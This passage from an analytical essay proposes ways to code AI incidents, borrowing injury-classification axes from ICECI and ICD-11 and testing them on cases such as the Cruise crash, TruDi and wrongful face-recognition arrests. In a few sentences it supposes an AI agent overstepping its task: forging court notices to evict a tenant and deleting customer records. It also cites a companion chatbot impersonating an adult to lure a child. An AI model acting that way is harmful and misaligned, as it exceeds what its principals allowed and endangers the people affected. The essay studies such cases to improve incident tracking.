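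A false statement delivers no harmful energy, but it can lead to a physical injury that the ICECI can code. If a chatbot gives the wrong dose of a medicine and somebody takes it, the direct mechanism is poisoning (6), which coders can already record. The ICECI has no code for bad advice as the underlying mechanism, which is also meant to be a physical event. Cases in which a chatbot's replies precede self-harm have the same gap and raise a harder question about intent. If a scammer clones a voice and empties somebody's savings account, the ICECI has nothing to record, because there is no injury.

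A defender of the axis could reply that injury coders already handle cases in which nothing reaches the body. ICD-10 has codes for lack of food (X53), neglect and abandonment (Y06), and surgical or medical care that was not given (Y66), and the ICECI covers neglect and privation. If a starving child counts as an injury case, a patient whose insurer's software refuses a necessary operation could count too.

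The reply works for that patient but less well for someone whose bank's software refuses a loan. Physiology sets a rough limit on how long a person can go without food. There is no such limit for a loan, so a coder would have to decide whether the applicant was entitled to one. Even ICD-10 classifies withheld necessities differently depending on who was responsible. It lists lack of food among the accidents, neglect among the assaults, and care not given among the medical mishaps. The existing codes therefore show that a mechanism can be an omission, but coders can recognise one only if they know what should have happened.

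Mechanism could also be described in terms of control. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) adapts a method from safety engineering called System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats accidents as failures to control a process. The analyst starts with losses, which can include anything stakeholders value, and draws a diagram of who or what controls what. The analyst then looks for unsafe control actions, which include doing something harmful, failing to do something necessary, and doing the right thing at the wrong time. One of the three systems the paper analyses is an early-warning model for sepsis in premature babies. If that model failed to give a needed alert, the omission would be an unsafe control action.

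STPA can handle omissions and non-physical losses, and it includes people whom a crash timeline tends to leave out. An STPA analysis of the Cruise crash would probably identify the decision to let a car pull over before remote staff had looked at the scene. But STPA examines one system in depth. The hazards depend on where the analyst draws the system's boundary, and the losses depend on whose values count. Two analysts could produce sound but different diagrams of the same incident, which would make incidents hard to count across a database. Control helps explain how a harm came about, but it doesn't provide a short list of codes as energy does.

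### An illustrative list of non-physical pathways

Without a single mechanism common to all AI harms, the practical option is to list the routes by which AI systems harm people and test how well the list works. The five pathways below are illustrative and are not part of the ICECI or any other standard. As in injury coding, they describe what happened to the harmed person.

| Pathway | Example | Where somebody could interrupt it |
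|---|---|---|
| A person acts on a false output | A traveller misses a flight because a chatbot gave the wrong time | Check the output before acting |
| Somebody applies a decision to a person | A school expels a student whom software flagged for cheating | Review and appeal |
| Synthetic content deceives a person | A parent sends money to a cloned voice | Confirm who is calling |
| Information about a person gets out | A chatbot reveals one user's address to another | Keep less data, restrict access |
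| A person doesn't get a service | An insurer's software refuses an operation | A backup route to the service |

Some of these pathways overlap. A parent tricked by a cloned voice into sending money has also acted on a false output. We can separate the two by what the person was wrong about. If they mistook who was speaking, or took invented footage for a recording, the pathway is synthetic content, whatever its maker intended. If they knew they were dealing with a machine and believed something false that it generated, the pathway is a false output. This test is better than asking whether somebody meant to deceive, which would combine mechanism with intent, as ICD-10 does.

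A refused operation is both a decision and a missing service. Under the ICECI's two-mechanism rule, the coder can record the decision as the underlying mechanism and the missing service as the direct one. If the patient then dies of the untreated disease, the coder has to add a further step. A wrongful arrest after a false face match also has two steps, but they involve different people. A police officer acts on a false output, and the suspect is subject to the resulting decision. Most overlaps between pathways are sequences like these, so coders can handle them by putting the pathways in order.

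The list is not exhaustive. Suppose somebody uses an image generator to make sexual pictures of a classmate and shares them with an obvious "AI" label. The pictures clearly harm the classmate, even though they deceive nobody, reveal no real information and withhold no service. This case needs a sixth pathway, for content that harms the person it depicts or the person who sees it. An AI agent that deletes a company's customer records would need a seventh, because the system acts on the property directly, without anyone having to believe or decide anything. More cases would presumably require more pathways, and harms that build up slowly across a population may not fit any of them.

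The objection from energy is strongest here. Injury coders have a reason from physics to think their list is nearly complete, whereas a list of AI pathways is only as complete as the cases somebody has tried it on. The ICECI's "other specified" code would partly remedy this. If coders had to describe each case they put there, the database's editors could see when a new pathway was becoming common. This gives less assurance than Haddon had, but it may be enough for counting.

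Haddon's strategies carry over surprisingly well to some pathways. Personal data behaves a little like stored energy, in that a company can decline to collect it, hold less of it, prevent its release, put a barrier around it or detect a leak early. A refused operation involves nothing to contain, and the useful measures are closer to those for hunger, such as a second source of supply. It's hard to see what strengthening the person would mean for somebody whose face appears in a forged video.

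### Pathways and technical failures

GMF records technical failures rather than the pathways by which harm reaches people. Pittaras and McGregor give "concept drift" and "distributional bias" as examples of failure causes. Both are faults in how a system was built or how it fits the world, and don't describe how anyone was harmed. Annotators recorded an average of nearly four failure causes per incident in their first 41 incidents, so adding more detail about failures would not supply this missing information.

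The Cruise crash is a physical example of the difference between a technical failure and the mechanism of harm. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed, but the collision software had misjudged where the impact was, which an engineer would want recorded as a failure. The mechanism was the car dragging a woman along the road. Many other errors could have led to the same dragging, and this error could have been harmless if the car had hit a traffic cone.

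Pittaras and McGregor demonstrate GMF on a translation incident from 2017. A Palestinian man posted "good morning" in Arabic on Facebook, the site's software translated it into Hebrew as "attack them", and Israeli police arrested him. GMF's annotators would look for what failed in the translation system. On the illustrative list, the underlying pathway is that officers acted on a false output, and the direct pathway is their decision to arrest him. A better translation model would have addressed the technical failure. Having an Arabic speaker read the post before the arrest would have interrupted the pathway, whatever had caused the mistranslation.

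## Object: where the AI system appears in the record

In the ICECI, an object is a thing or substance that conveys the mechanism to the injured person. Facebook's translation software and other AI systems may not fit that definition, even though the object axis looks like the natural place for them. A coder can list up to three objects: underlying, direct and intermediate. The woman's fall in the kitchen involves only an underlying and a direct object, but if she had grabbed a shelf and pulled it down with her, the shelf could be an intermediate object.

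Software rarely injures anyone directly. In the Cruise crash, the cars and the road physically injured the pedestrian. If somebody takes the wrong dose on a chatbot's advice, the medicine causes the harm. Citeline's trade-press article *MHRA Issues Guidance On Recognizing And Reporting Medtech Software Adverse Events* reports that the UK's medical device regulator considers indirect harm the most likely outcome of an incident with medical software.

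The ICECI's list of objects includes vehicles, machinery and medical devices but has no code for software as such, so a coder would have to use "other specified". Find-A-Code's *Objects, living things or substances involved in causing injury* (2025) reproduces ICD-11's list, which has 26 headings, including one for camping equipment but none for software.

ICD-11 is more useful for medical devices, which have their own sets of extension codes. Find-A-Code's *XE8UU Computer software component of medical device* (2025) lists a code for software that is part of a device, with narrower codes for drivers and interfaces. Find-A-Code's *Aspects of incidents related to devices* (2025) includes "computer software problem" (XE85E). Neither code distinguishes a neural network from an ordinary program, and neither suits the software in a robotaxi, which isn't a medical device.

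### Object, component or contributing factor

A database could record an AI system as an object in its own right, as a component of another object, or as a factor that coders ask about in every case. The entries below are illustrative and don't come from any existing standard.

| Way of recording AI | The Cruise crash | A wrong dose from a chatbot | What an analyst could count |
|---|---|---|---|
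| Object | Driving software, alongside the Nissan and the robotaxi | Chatbot (underlying), medicine (direct) | Harms in which a coder judged the AI to be one of the things that produced them |
| Component | Robotaxi, with driving software as a part | Nothing obvious to attach the chatbot to | Harms from each kind of product, with and without AI |
| Contributing factor | AI in use: yes | AI in use: yes, if anybody asks | The share of all injuries in which AI was in use |

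Treating AI as an object works best for a chatbot, which people use as a product in itself, and badly for a car. With only three slots for objects, recording the driving software would mean leaving out the Nissan, the robotaxi or the road, so an analyst could no longer rely on the object axis to find every vehicle.

Coding the AI system as a component keeps the vehicle in the record, but coders may describe the component only as "software". The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) publishes codes for reporting problems with devices, and a coding guide from IMDRF (2026) includes an example of an AI system that reads chest X-rays. The system failed to flag pneumonia in a 73-year-old with chronic lung disease, who ended up in intensive care. The guide codes the problem as a false negative result and the component as "Computer Software". AI appears only in the codes for the manufacturer's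 investigation, which traced the error to training data with too few elderly patients who had other illnesses. An analyst searching for AI would therefore miss this case until the investigation was over, and would miss it permanently if nobody investigated.

The ICECI's alcohol item is a model for the third approach, because the coder answers it whatever the mechanism or object. Find-A-Code's *Dimensions of external causes* (2026) shows that ICD-11 also keeps alcohol use separate from objects. An analyst can then calculate what share of falls involved drinking, including falls that nobody would have reported as alcohol cases. Analysts can't calculate a similar figure from AI incident databases, because a case enters them only after somebody has connected it with AI.

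If ordinary injury surveillance included an equivalent question about AI, emergency department staff would ask it when someone came in after a crash or an overdose, just as they might ask about drinking. They could find cases that journalists never hear about, such as a patient who took a chatbot's advice on a dose. Even a large number of "no" answers would be useful, because no current database has them.

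AI involvement can be harder to detect than alcohol, which shows up in blood and on the breath. A patient may not know that software helped to read a scan. The question could also become meaningless if it covered every phone with predictive text. A narrower version might ask whether an AI system was controlling equipment, advising somebody or making a decision about the injured person at the time, with the answers yes, no, undetermined and unspecified. Even then, a "yes" would show only that AI was present. If most drivers use AI assistance, most crashes will involve it, whether or not it makes driving safer.

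Hospitals could probably answer only the contributing-factor question. Regulators and the people who run AI incident databases would also want to record the component, and to use the object slot for systems like chatbots that aren't part of anything else.

### Harm, cause and mode

ICD-11 has a separate scheme for harm from health care, and it may suit AI better than the object axis does. As Southern, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *The three-part model for coding causes and mechanisms of healthcare-related adverse events*, explain, the coder links three things: the harm to the patient, the health-care activity that caused it, and the mode, meaning the way in which the cause did harm. In one of their examples, a doctor mistakenly prescribes three times the usual dose of a diabetes drug, and the patient's blood sugar drops too low:

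`5A21/PL00&XM8S35/PL13.0`

The harm is low blood sugar (5A21). The cause is a drug (PL00), specifically an antidiabetic (XM8S35), and the mode is an overdose (PL13.0).

The four classes of cause are procedures, devices, drugs and everything else, and each has its own list of modes. The modes for devices include functional failure (PL12.1), operator error (PL12.5) and a combination of the two (PL12.6). The "everything else" list includes a necessary procedure that nobody provided (PL14.1), delayed diagnosis (PL14.A) and a "problem associated with clinical software" (PL14.8).

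The model doesn't require energy to reach a body, and it also allows for harm when nothing has failed. Southern and colleagues describe a patient who hallucinates after taking the right dose of a malaria drug, where the mode is harm despite correct use (PL13.2). Many AI incidents, including deepfakes, also involve harm without a failure.

The device list has no named mode for harm caused by a device that is working as designed, so a coder has to record a urinary infection from a catheter as "other specified" (PL12.Y). An AI version would need a specific code for this kind of harm.

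Modes that involve the operator look especially useful. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 903 AI-enabled devices with safety reports and recalls. Of the 43 recalled devices, 12 had reports of problems with how people used them, 11 of software problems and 10 of output problems. A device could appear in more than one group. A database with a code for faulty software but none for misuse or misunderstanding would miss many of these problems.

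The model can also record some near misses. AutoICD API's *Circumstances associated with a surgical or other medical device*, a page from a code look-up service, lists separate codes for functional device failures (QA61) and operator errors (QA64) that injured nobody.

There are good reasons not to adopt the whole model. Southern and colleagues say that coders should use it only when clinical records document a clear causal link, whereas the AIID accepts allegations. The model also doesn't cover intent, and its categories assume that somebody was providing care, so none of them fits a voice-cloning scam.

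Software is hard to classify even within health care. ICD-11's definition of a medical device, quoted in World of Taxonomy's *Surgical or other medical devices, implants or grafts*, covers instruments, machines, implants and similar articles but doesn't name software. Two careful coders could easily disagree about the chest X-ray system. One could treat it as a device that suffered a functional failure, while the other could put it under "everything else" and choose between a software problem and a delayed diagnosis. The best option is probably to borrow the separate question about mode, with a single list for all AI systems, and leave the four classes of cause to hospitals.

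### A stroke after sinus surgery

In June 2022, a surgeon in Fort Worth, Texas, operated on Erin Ralph's sinuses using the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. Ralph had a stroke. She alleges in a lawsuit that TruDi "misled and misdirected" the surgeon, Marc Dean, who injured a carotid artery, and that this led to a blood clot. According to Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), a second patient, Donna Fernihough, had a stroke after Dean operated on her with TruDi in May 2023, and has also sued. Acclarent, which sold TruDi, denies the allegations in both cases. Its owner, Integra LifeSciences, says there is no credible evidence of a causal connection between TruDi or its AI and any injury.

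Acclarent announced in 2021 that it had added AI to TruDi, which had then been on sale for about three years. Before then, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Between then and Reuters' investigation, the FDA received reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events, in which at least 10 people suffered injuries.

That is a striking rise, but it doesn't show that AI was responsible. The reports are unconfirmed, the FDA sometimes gets several about the same event, and Reuters doesn't say how many operations used TruDi before and after the change. Other explanations are also possible. RegDataLab's *Z-0415-2022 Class II Ongoing* (2021), a copy of an FDA recall notice, covers 1,543 TruDi suction instruments that Acclarent had calibrated incorrectly, and lists damage to the carotid artery among the possible results. In 2023,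 Acclarent recalled a version of the software that displayed the tip of a scraping instrument in the wrong place. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) gives the cause as "Software Design Change" and doesn't mention AI.

Neither recall covers the balloon that Reuters describes Dean using on Ralph, so the recalls may be unrelated to her stroke. But the calibration errors show that TruDi could give surgeons a wrong position without any fault in its AI.

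The AI's function also matters. Acclarent said that TruDi's machine learning identified parts of the patient's anatomy and calculated "the shortest, valid path between two points specified by the physician". Ralph's complaint is about the position of the instruments, and tracking an instrument could be a separate function from planning a route. If Dean never used the route planner, and the tracking didn't depend on machine learning, this was an ordinary navigation fault in a product that happened to contain AI. If the software mislabelled the anatomy around the instrument, it was an AI failure. The public accounts don't show which of these happened, if either did.

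Applying CSET's test for whether an AI system caused a harm requires knowing whether the AI function was running. Records that omit this merge three kinds of case: harm while somebody was using a device, harm due to the device, and harm due to its AI. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) distinguish these in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, their study of 943 FDA reports. Their sample included two deaths of people who used a blood glucose monitor, and neither report gave any reason to think the device was to blame.

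Larger counts have the same problem. Reuters found at least 1,401 reports, filed between 2021 and October 2025, about products on the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices. At least 115 of them mentioned software, algorithms or programming. The number of AI failures could be well below 115, since ordinary software has bugs too. It could also be higher, because someone reporting a wrong result may not know that AI produced it.

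ICD-11's three-part model would not reliably record TruDi's involvement in the Ralph case. If investigators found that TruDi had displayed the wrong position, an illustrative coding would give the cause as an ear, nose and throat device (PK92, in AutoICD API's *Surgical or other medical devices, implants or grafts*) and the mode as functional failure. If Dean had misread a correct display, the mode would be operator error. If the hospital's records established only that the operation had torn an artery, the coder would choose a surgical procedure as the cause and "cut, puncture or tear" (PL11.0) as the mode, leaving TruDi out of the record.

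### Which system, and which version

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1436* (2026) names both the system in the Ralph case, TruDi, and its route planner, TruPath. This is more specific than a code that records only "AI involved". The illustrative object record below adds the other identifiers an analyst would need.

| Identifier | Entry for the Ralph case |
|---|---|
| Product | TruDi Navigation System |
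| AI function | TruPath (alleged) |
| AI function in use | Unspecified |
| Underlying model | Unspecified |
| Software version | Unspecified |
| Developer | Acclarent (disputed) |
| Deployer | Marc Dean |

The version is probably the most important missing entry. In the IMDRF's chest X-ray example, the problem appeared only in version 2.3, after an update meant to improve the detection of other conditions. Counting by product name would mix patients whose scans went through the faulty version with patients whose scans didn't. The FDA's recall notice for TruDi avoids this by giving a device identifier and two builds, 2.3.1.144 and 2.3.1.166. A later FDA clearance document is for "TruDi Navigation System V3", so the name alone covers several systems.

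The model and the product need separate entries because one language model can run inside hundreds of products, and a company can change the model behind a chatbot without renaming the chatbot. If the same false medical claim appears in three companies' apps that share a model, the model is worth investigating. If it appears in only one of them, the fault may lie in that company's instructions or data.

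It can be hard to establish who developed and who deployed even a physical product. Acclarent says in court filings that it only distributed TruDi and did not design or manufacture it, although the FDA's recall notice lists it under "Recalling Firm/Manufacturer". The AIID gives the surgeon as the deployer, but an editor could reasonably have chosen the hospital. A record should therefore allow several organisations, each with its role, and mark any disputed roles.

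A list of technologies on the object axis, with codes for neural networks, transformers and so on, would quickly go out of date. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a technology-based taxonomy from before the transformer era would now put most incidents under "other". Frequent revision helps, but it is a lot of work and makes old and new figures harder to compare. Even for medical devices, IMDRF (2026) received 380 requests to change its codes in one yearly cycle and accepted 128.

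A product name and version number don't go out of date in this way. If coders record them, the database's editors can keep a separate table of the technology each version used, and revise only that table when the categories change.

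## Place and activity: who could have prevented the harm

A product name and version can lead an analyst to the company behind an AI system, but another sector may have had a better chance of preventing the harm. The ICECI's place and activity axes help analysts identify that sector. Most types of place have an owner or operator who can make them safer, and many activities have somebody in charge, such as an employer or a school. The ICECI's developers recommend reading the two axes together because either one alone can miss a sector that could have acted.

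### The rules for injuries

The coder records the place where the injured person was when things started to go wrong. If a factory worker breathes in fumes and collapses at home that evening, the place is the factory. If the exact spot is part of a larger place that one organization owns or operates, the coder records the larger place. If a child slips in a school canteen, for example, the place is the school, which is responsible for the canteen floor.

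For activity, the coder records what the injured person was doing. If a delivery van hits a jogger, the activity is exercise, even though the driver was working. When two categories fit, the coder uses whichever comes first in the manual's list, which starts with paid work.

The manual's example is a bus driver who hits a tree. The place is a road, and the activity is paid work because, although the driver was both working and travelling, paid work comes first in the list. The crash is therefore both a traffic event and an occupational one. A road authority could put a barrier in front of the tree, and the bus company could change a shift pattern that leaves its drivers exhausted. An analyst who adds traffic injuries to occupational injuries will count this driver twice, but double counting is easier to correct than a case that one of the two agencies never sees.

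None of these rules requires the coder to decide who was at fault. For example, the road authority may be able to move the tree even if it did nothing wrong.

### Where an AI incident happens

Suppose a man at home in Leeds asks a chatbot about his medicine and gets a wrong answer. The chatbot is in a pharmacy chain's app, the chain rents the language model from an American company, and the model runs in a data centre in Ireland. Under the ICECI's rule, the place is his home. If he had fallen, recording that would be useful, because a landlord or housing authority can fit a handrail. But no change to his home would correct the chatbot's answer.

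An AI version of the place axis could record the person's physical location, the digital platform or the organisation that deployed the system. The entries below are illustrative.

| Case | Physical location | Digital platform | Deploying organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A robotaxi hits a pedestrian | Road | None | Taxi company |
| A pharmacy's chatbot gives a wrong dose | Home | Pharmacy's app | Pharmacy chain |
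| A pupil shares a fake sexual image of a classmate | Wherever the classmate was | Social network | None |
| A bank's software refuses a loan | Home or bank branch | Bank's website, if the applicant used it | Bank |

Physical location is useful when the system acts on the physical world, or when whoever runs the place also controls how AI is used there, as a hospital or school may. In other cases, it mostly records where the person was when they used the system. The server's location is even less useful, since moving the model to another data centre wouldn't change its answers. The country matters because it affects which regulator has authority, but the ICECI's place codes cover types of place, not countries.

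A platform is the closest digital equivalent of a road or a shopping centre. Its operator can remove a fake image it didn't make, much as a road authority can clear ice. But the rule of recording the whole rather than the part works badly here. Meta owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, so a strict coder would record all three as Meta and lose track of which service had the problem. A hierarchical code, with the company first and the service second, would keep both. Recording the platform doesn't help with systems the public never sees, such as software that a bank's staff use to assess loans.

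The deploying organisation usually fits the purpose of the axis best, because it chose the system, decides what staff do with the output, and can stop using the system. But it isn't a place, and in the fake-image case there is no organisation to record. A database should therefore give the deployer its own field, as the AIID does, and keep place for physical locations, with an added code for "online" and the name of the platform. If coders had to choose between the road and the taxi company, analysts would lose one of the two sectors that the coding in the bus-driver example is meant to keep.

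### The arrest of Robert Williams

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a watch theft he did not commit. The case against him had begun with a false face-recognition match. The table follows the *First Amended Complaint* (2023), which the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and its partners filed for Williams in a lawsuit that the city later settled.

| Date | Event | Where Williams was |
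|---|---|---|
| 2 October 2018 | A man steals five watches from a Shinola shop in Detroit | Driving home from work, outside the city |
| 11 March 2019 | Michigan State Police search for a face from the shop's video and return Williams's expired licence photo | Unspecified |
| 30 July 2019 | A security contractor who wasn't in the shop during the theft picks Williams from six photos | Unspecified |
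| 25 August 2019 | Detroit police put their request for an arrest warrant to a magistrate, who approves it | Unspecified |
| September 2019 | Detroit police ban face recognition in non-violent theft cases, but the warrant stands | Unspecified |
| 9 January 2020 | Officers arrest Williams in front of his family and hold him for about 30 hours | His driveway |

An injury coder has to decide when things started to go wrong for Williams. If they started with the arrest, the place is his home, which includes the driveway. If they started with the false match, the place is unspecified, because his location that day isn't in the complaint. If they started with the theft, he was on a road. A reader can't tell from any of these places who could have prevented the arrest.

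Recording where the mistakes happened would be more informative. The shop is a commercial area, and its owner could have installed cameras that gave a clearer view of the thief. The state police office is presumably a public building, and the people there could have refused to search with a blurry image, or reported the other possible matches and the software's confidence score. But the coder would have to pick one of several mistakes, and the choice would depend partly on who seemed most to blame. The ICECI's rule avoids this by using the injured person's location.

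Activity doesn't help identify who could have prevented the harm either. Williams had just come home from work and had done nothing that involved the software. ICD-10's activity codes count the journey to and from a job as working for income, so a coder could record his arrest as work-related, although his employer had no part in it. Earlier that day, officers had phoned him at work and threatened to come there and "cause a scene". If they had arrested him there, the place would have been a workplace and the activity paid work, but the same people could have prevented the arrest.

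Place and activity also fail to identify who could have prevented the harm to Angela Lipps. US marshals arrested her in Tennessee in July 2025 while she was babysitting four children. TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026) reports that she is suing the city of Fargo, North Dakota, and a detective. Neither her location nor her babysitting would lead an analyst to Fargo.

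The deploying organisation is a much better guide to who could have prevented the harm. White (2024) reported for the Associated Press that Detroit agreed to pay Williams $300,000 and change how its police use face recognition. Under the agreement, according to the ACLU's *Civil Rights Advocates Achieve the Nation's Strongest Police Department Policy*, Detroit police can no longer arrest somebody on a face-recognition result alone, or on a photo lineup that directly follows one. They need independent evidence before they hold such a lineup, and they had to audit every case since 2017 in which they used face recognition to get a warrant.

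According to the local news site BridgeDetroit, the department ran nine searches in 2025, down 91 percent from 2023, and attributes the drop to the new rules. Fewer searches probably mean fewer chances for a false match to lead to an arrest. The drop doesn't prove that wrongful arrests fell, since the department has no figures on how many searches led to arrests.

Courts are also looking at what police do with a face recognition match. In November 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky refused to dismiss a suit against a detective over the arrest of Alain Vizcay Osorio for check fraud. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) quotes the ruling that police can't make arrests on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". Osorio's complaint states that the department's policy already treated matches only as leads. If so, the department had a rule that might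 have prevented the arrest, and it could have done more to enforce it.

A single field for the deployer can still omit an agency that was involved. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 74* lists Detroit police as the deployer in Williams's case and DataWorks Plus as the developer, but not the state police who ran the search. The state police were not a party to his lawsuit, and they still run searches for other agencies, including the Detroit police. In Florida, Robert Dillon is suing three agencies over one false match, according to the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026).

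The same AIID page has an older CSET label that rates the system's autonomy as "high", meaning that no human took part in carrying out the system's action. That seems inconsistent with the complaint. In it, a detective, a security contractor, a supervisor, a prosecutor's office and a magistrate were all involved between the match and the arrest. Detroit's police chief at the time called the detective's work "clearly sloppy, sloppy investigative work". An analyst relying on the autonomy label would look for a fix in the software and miss most of the people who could have stopped the arrest.

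### Activity, task and sector

AI incident databases already record the system's task and the sector that used it, which are easy to confuse with the affected person's activity. The OECD's *Detroit Police Facial Recognition Misidentifications Lead to Lawsuits and Policy Changes* (2026), an AIM entry, gives the task as "recognition/object detection", the industry as "government, security, and defence" and the business function as "compliance and justice". It describes the affected people only as the "general public". An analyst could not learn from these fields that Williams was on his way home from work.

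A database's sources sometimes include that information. GMF's annotators attached a sentence from a news story to Williams's AIID record to justify classifying the system's goal as face recognition. The sentence describes him in his office at an automotive supply company when the police called. It gives both his location and his activity, but the annotators used it only to classify the software.

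For identifying who could have prevented the harm, the sector is far more useful than the activity in Williams's case, but the activity can be more useful with general-purpose chatbots. Suppose three people use the same chatbot. A pupil hands in an essay with invented sources and fails the course. A bookkeeper files a client's tax return using a rule that doesn't exist. A lonely teenager spends so much time confiding in the chatbot that she stops seeing her friends. The developer could act in all three cases, but who else could act depends on the activity. The pupil's school could teach pupils to check sources, and the bookkeeper's employer could require a second person to review returns. For the teenager, it might be her parents, an app store that sets age limits or a regulator responsible for child safety.

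The object and the task would be the same in all three records. CSET's sector field might separate the pupil from the other two, since the AI Incident Database counts 15 incidents in education. The field suits the teenager badly, because sectors describe what organisations do and she was using the chatbot in her own time. The ICECI's activity axis would separate all three, because it has categories for education, paid work and leisure. Companionship would need its own code under leisure, because a lonely teenager and somebody playing a game need very different protection.

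*Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), which analyzes 202 privacy and ethics incidents, includes a more serious example. A companion chatbot pretended to be a man of 25 and tried to get a girl of 13 to come to a park close by. The park's operator could have done little about this. Under the ICECI's place rule, the coder would record where the girl was when the conversation started to go wrong, and would record the activity as companionship.

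The rule for ties, which picks the activity that comes first in the list, needs changing, though. If a nurse talks to a companion chatbot during a quiet night shift and comes to harm, the rule codes the activity as paid work, which suggests that the hospital could have prevented the harm. An AI version should record what the person was using the system for, and use the list order only when that is unclear. But a long conversation can begin with homework and end with the user confiding in the chatbot. The coder would have to find the point where things started to go wrong, which may be impossible without the full transcript.

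### People who never used the system

The man with the pharmacy app was a user, meaning he operated or addressed the AI system himself. Williams was a subject, because the system's output was about him as an individual. The pedestrian in the Cruise crash was a bystander. The robotaxi's software detected and tracked her, but it would have done the same for anyone crossing there. Williams's two young daughters, who watched the arrest, were also bystanders, and according to the complaint they still cried about it years later.

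*Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* criticises an earlier scheme, which sorts affected parties into users, subjects, institutions and the public, for oversimplifying incidents. The objection is fair if these groups are the main description of an incident, but it matters less if they are one axis among several, because the other axes can supply the missing detail.

Adding a "not a user" code to the activity axis would be the simplest way to handle people like Williams. It would keep his arrest out of the work-related cases and also fit people whom software scores, profiles or depicts without their knowledge. The illustrative table tests the code on people who didn't operate the system.

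| Person | Relation to the system | Activity | Does the activity help to find who could act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Williams | Subject | Returning from work | No |
| Classmate in a fake sexual image | Subject | Could be anything | No |
| Erin Ralph, the sinus patient | Subject | Receiving medical care | Yes, the hospital |
| Loan applicant | Subject | Applying for a loan | Yes, the bank |
| Pedestrian in the Cruise crash | Bystander | Crossing a road | Yes, the taxi company and the road authority |

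The code would fail for the patient, the loan applicant and the pedestrian, because it would replace a more informative activity. The ICECI has a category for being taken care of, which fits a patient whose surgeon uses an AI system. A person's relation to the system therefore needs its own axis, with the values user, subject and bystander. Coders should be able to record more than one value, because a user whose address a chatbot reveals to a stranger is also a subject.

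The activity axis would still need a code for Williams and the classmate. Neither "unspecified" nor "undetermined" would be right for Williams, because the record shows what he was doing and nobody had trouble finding out. The ICECI rarely needs "not applicable" here, because everybody who suffers a physical injury is doing something at the time, even if only sleeping. An AI version does need it. To keep coders from using it whenever the activity seems unimportant, it should be allowed only if the person had no contact with the system, or with the organisation using it, before the system produced the harmful output.

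Under that rule, activity is "not applicable" for Williams, who had no dealings with the police before the false match, and for the classmate. The activities of the patient, the loan applicant and the pedestrian are still recorded. The rule is harder to apply to someone whose employer has been scoring their emails for years. That person has been in contact with the employer throughout, and "paid work" is a useful answer because it points to the employer. If a data broker they had never heard of did the scoring, the answer would be "not applicable", and the deployer field would have to show who could act.

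## Intent: whose purpose is coded

The ICECI has an axis for intent, which its manual defines as the role of human purpose in the injury event. WHO's *External causes of morbidity or mortality* (2024), the matching chapter of ICD-11, calls sorting injuries by whether somebody caused them deliberately "especially useful" for analysis and for finding ways to intervene. In an AI incident, knowing who deployed the system can help an analyst work out who could have prevented the harm, but not whether anybody meant to cause it.

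Coders choose one category for each case. The AI examples in the table are illustrative.

| ICECI category | Ordinary injury | AI case |
|---|---|---|
| Unintentional | A woman trips over a cord | A robotaxi drags a pedestrian |
| Intentional self-harm | A man deliberately injures himself | A user dies by suicide after months of talking to a chatbot |
| Assault | A punch in a bar | A stalker finds his victim with an AI tool and attacks her |
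| Legal intervention | Police injure a suspect during an arrest | The same, after a false face match |
| War | A shell hits a house | The same, after software picked the target |
| Undetermined | A coroner can't tell whether an overdose was deliberate | The same, even with the chatbot transcript |
| Complications of care | A surgeon tears an artery | The same, after a navigation system showed the wrong position |
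| Other specified | A known intent that fits no other category | The same |
| Unspecified | The record doesn't mention intent | A news story says only that a user died |

Legal intervention, war and complications of care describe settings more than purposes. In the 2012 slides *Injury & External Causes in ICD-11*, Harrison treats them as special values of intent because they combine badly with the usual mechanisms and objects. These values also don't show whether an AI system's output was correct, which matters for AI incidents. If officers had injured Robert Williams while arresting him, the coder would have recorded legal intervention whether the face match was right or wrong.

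Coders judge intent mainly from the incident rather than from the resulting injury. A man who shoves another man in an argument has committed an assault, even if he never expected him to fall and die. This is sensible because the severity of an injury depends partly on luck. It also suits cases where an attack using AI tools spreads further than the attacker planned.

### Cases that nobody has decided yet

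Harrison's slides propose an ICD-11 category called "intent pending", in addition to "undetermined", for cases with no formal decision yet. The external-cause chapter in the 2024 release has no block for it, so the proposal seems to have failed.

AI incident databases need the "pending" category more than hospitals do. A hospital usually codes a case after the patient has left, whereas an AI incident database may open a record on the day of the first news story, before a coroner or a court has looked at the case. If editors enter "undetermined" then, nobody can later separate the cases that investigators gave up on from the ones they hadn't started. A pending entry should carry a date so that editors can find old ones and check them again.

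### Dogs, small children and people in the line of fire

The ICECI manual has special rules for three situations in which intent is awkward to code, and each offers a possible analogy for AI.

A dog bite is unintentional, even if the dog meant to bite, because no person intended it. If the owner set the dog on somebody, the bite is an assault and the dog is the weapon. The same rule works for many AI incidents. The Cruise robotaxi's dragging of a pedestrian was unintentional because nobody wanted it to happen. Somebody who directs an AI agent to sabotage an ex-partner's insulin pump is using the agent as a weapon.

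The analogy is weaker when a person gives an AI agent a goal and the agent chooses the means. Suppose a landlord tells an agent to get a tenant out by the end of the month, and the agent sends the tenant forged court notices. The landlord wanted the tenant gone but may not have wanted a forgery. The dog rule allows only two answers, and neither describes this well. Unlike dog owners, developers also choose much of a system's behaviour during training, sometimes for commercial reasons, so it's harder to rule out a human purpose.

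Coders normally record self-injury by children under five as unintentional, without examining what a particular child understood. A database could adopt a similar convention for AI systems, which would spare coders from judging minds they can't examine. But the rule covers children who hurt themselves, and AI incidents nearly always involve harm to somebody else. Age also wouldn't work as a threshold for AI systems. Any threshold would have to rest on tests of what a system can do, and the database's editors would have to revisit it with each new generation of models.

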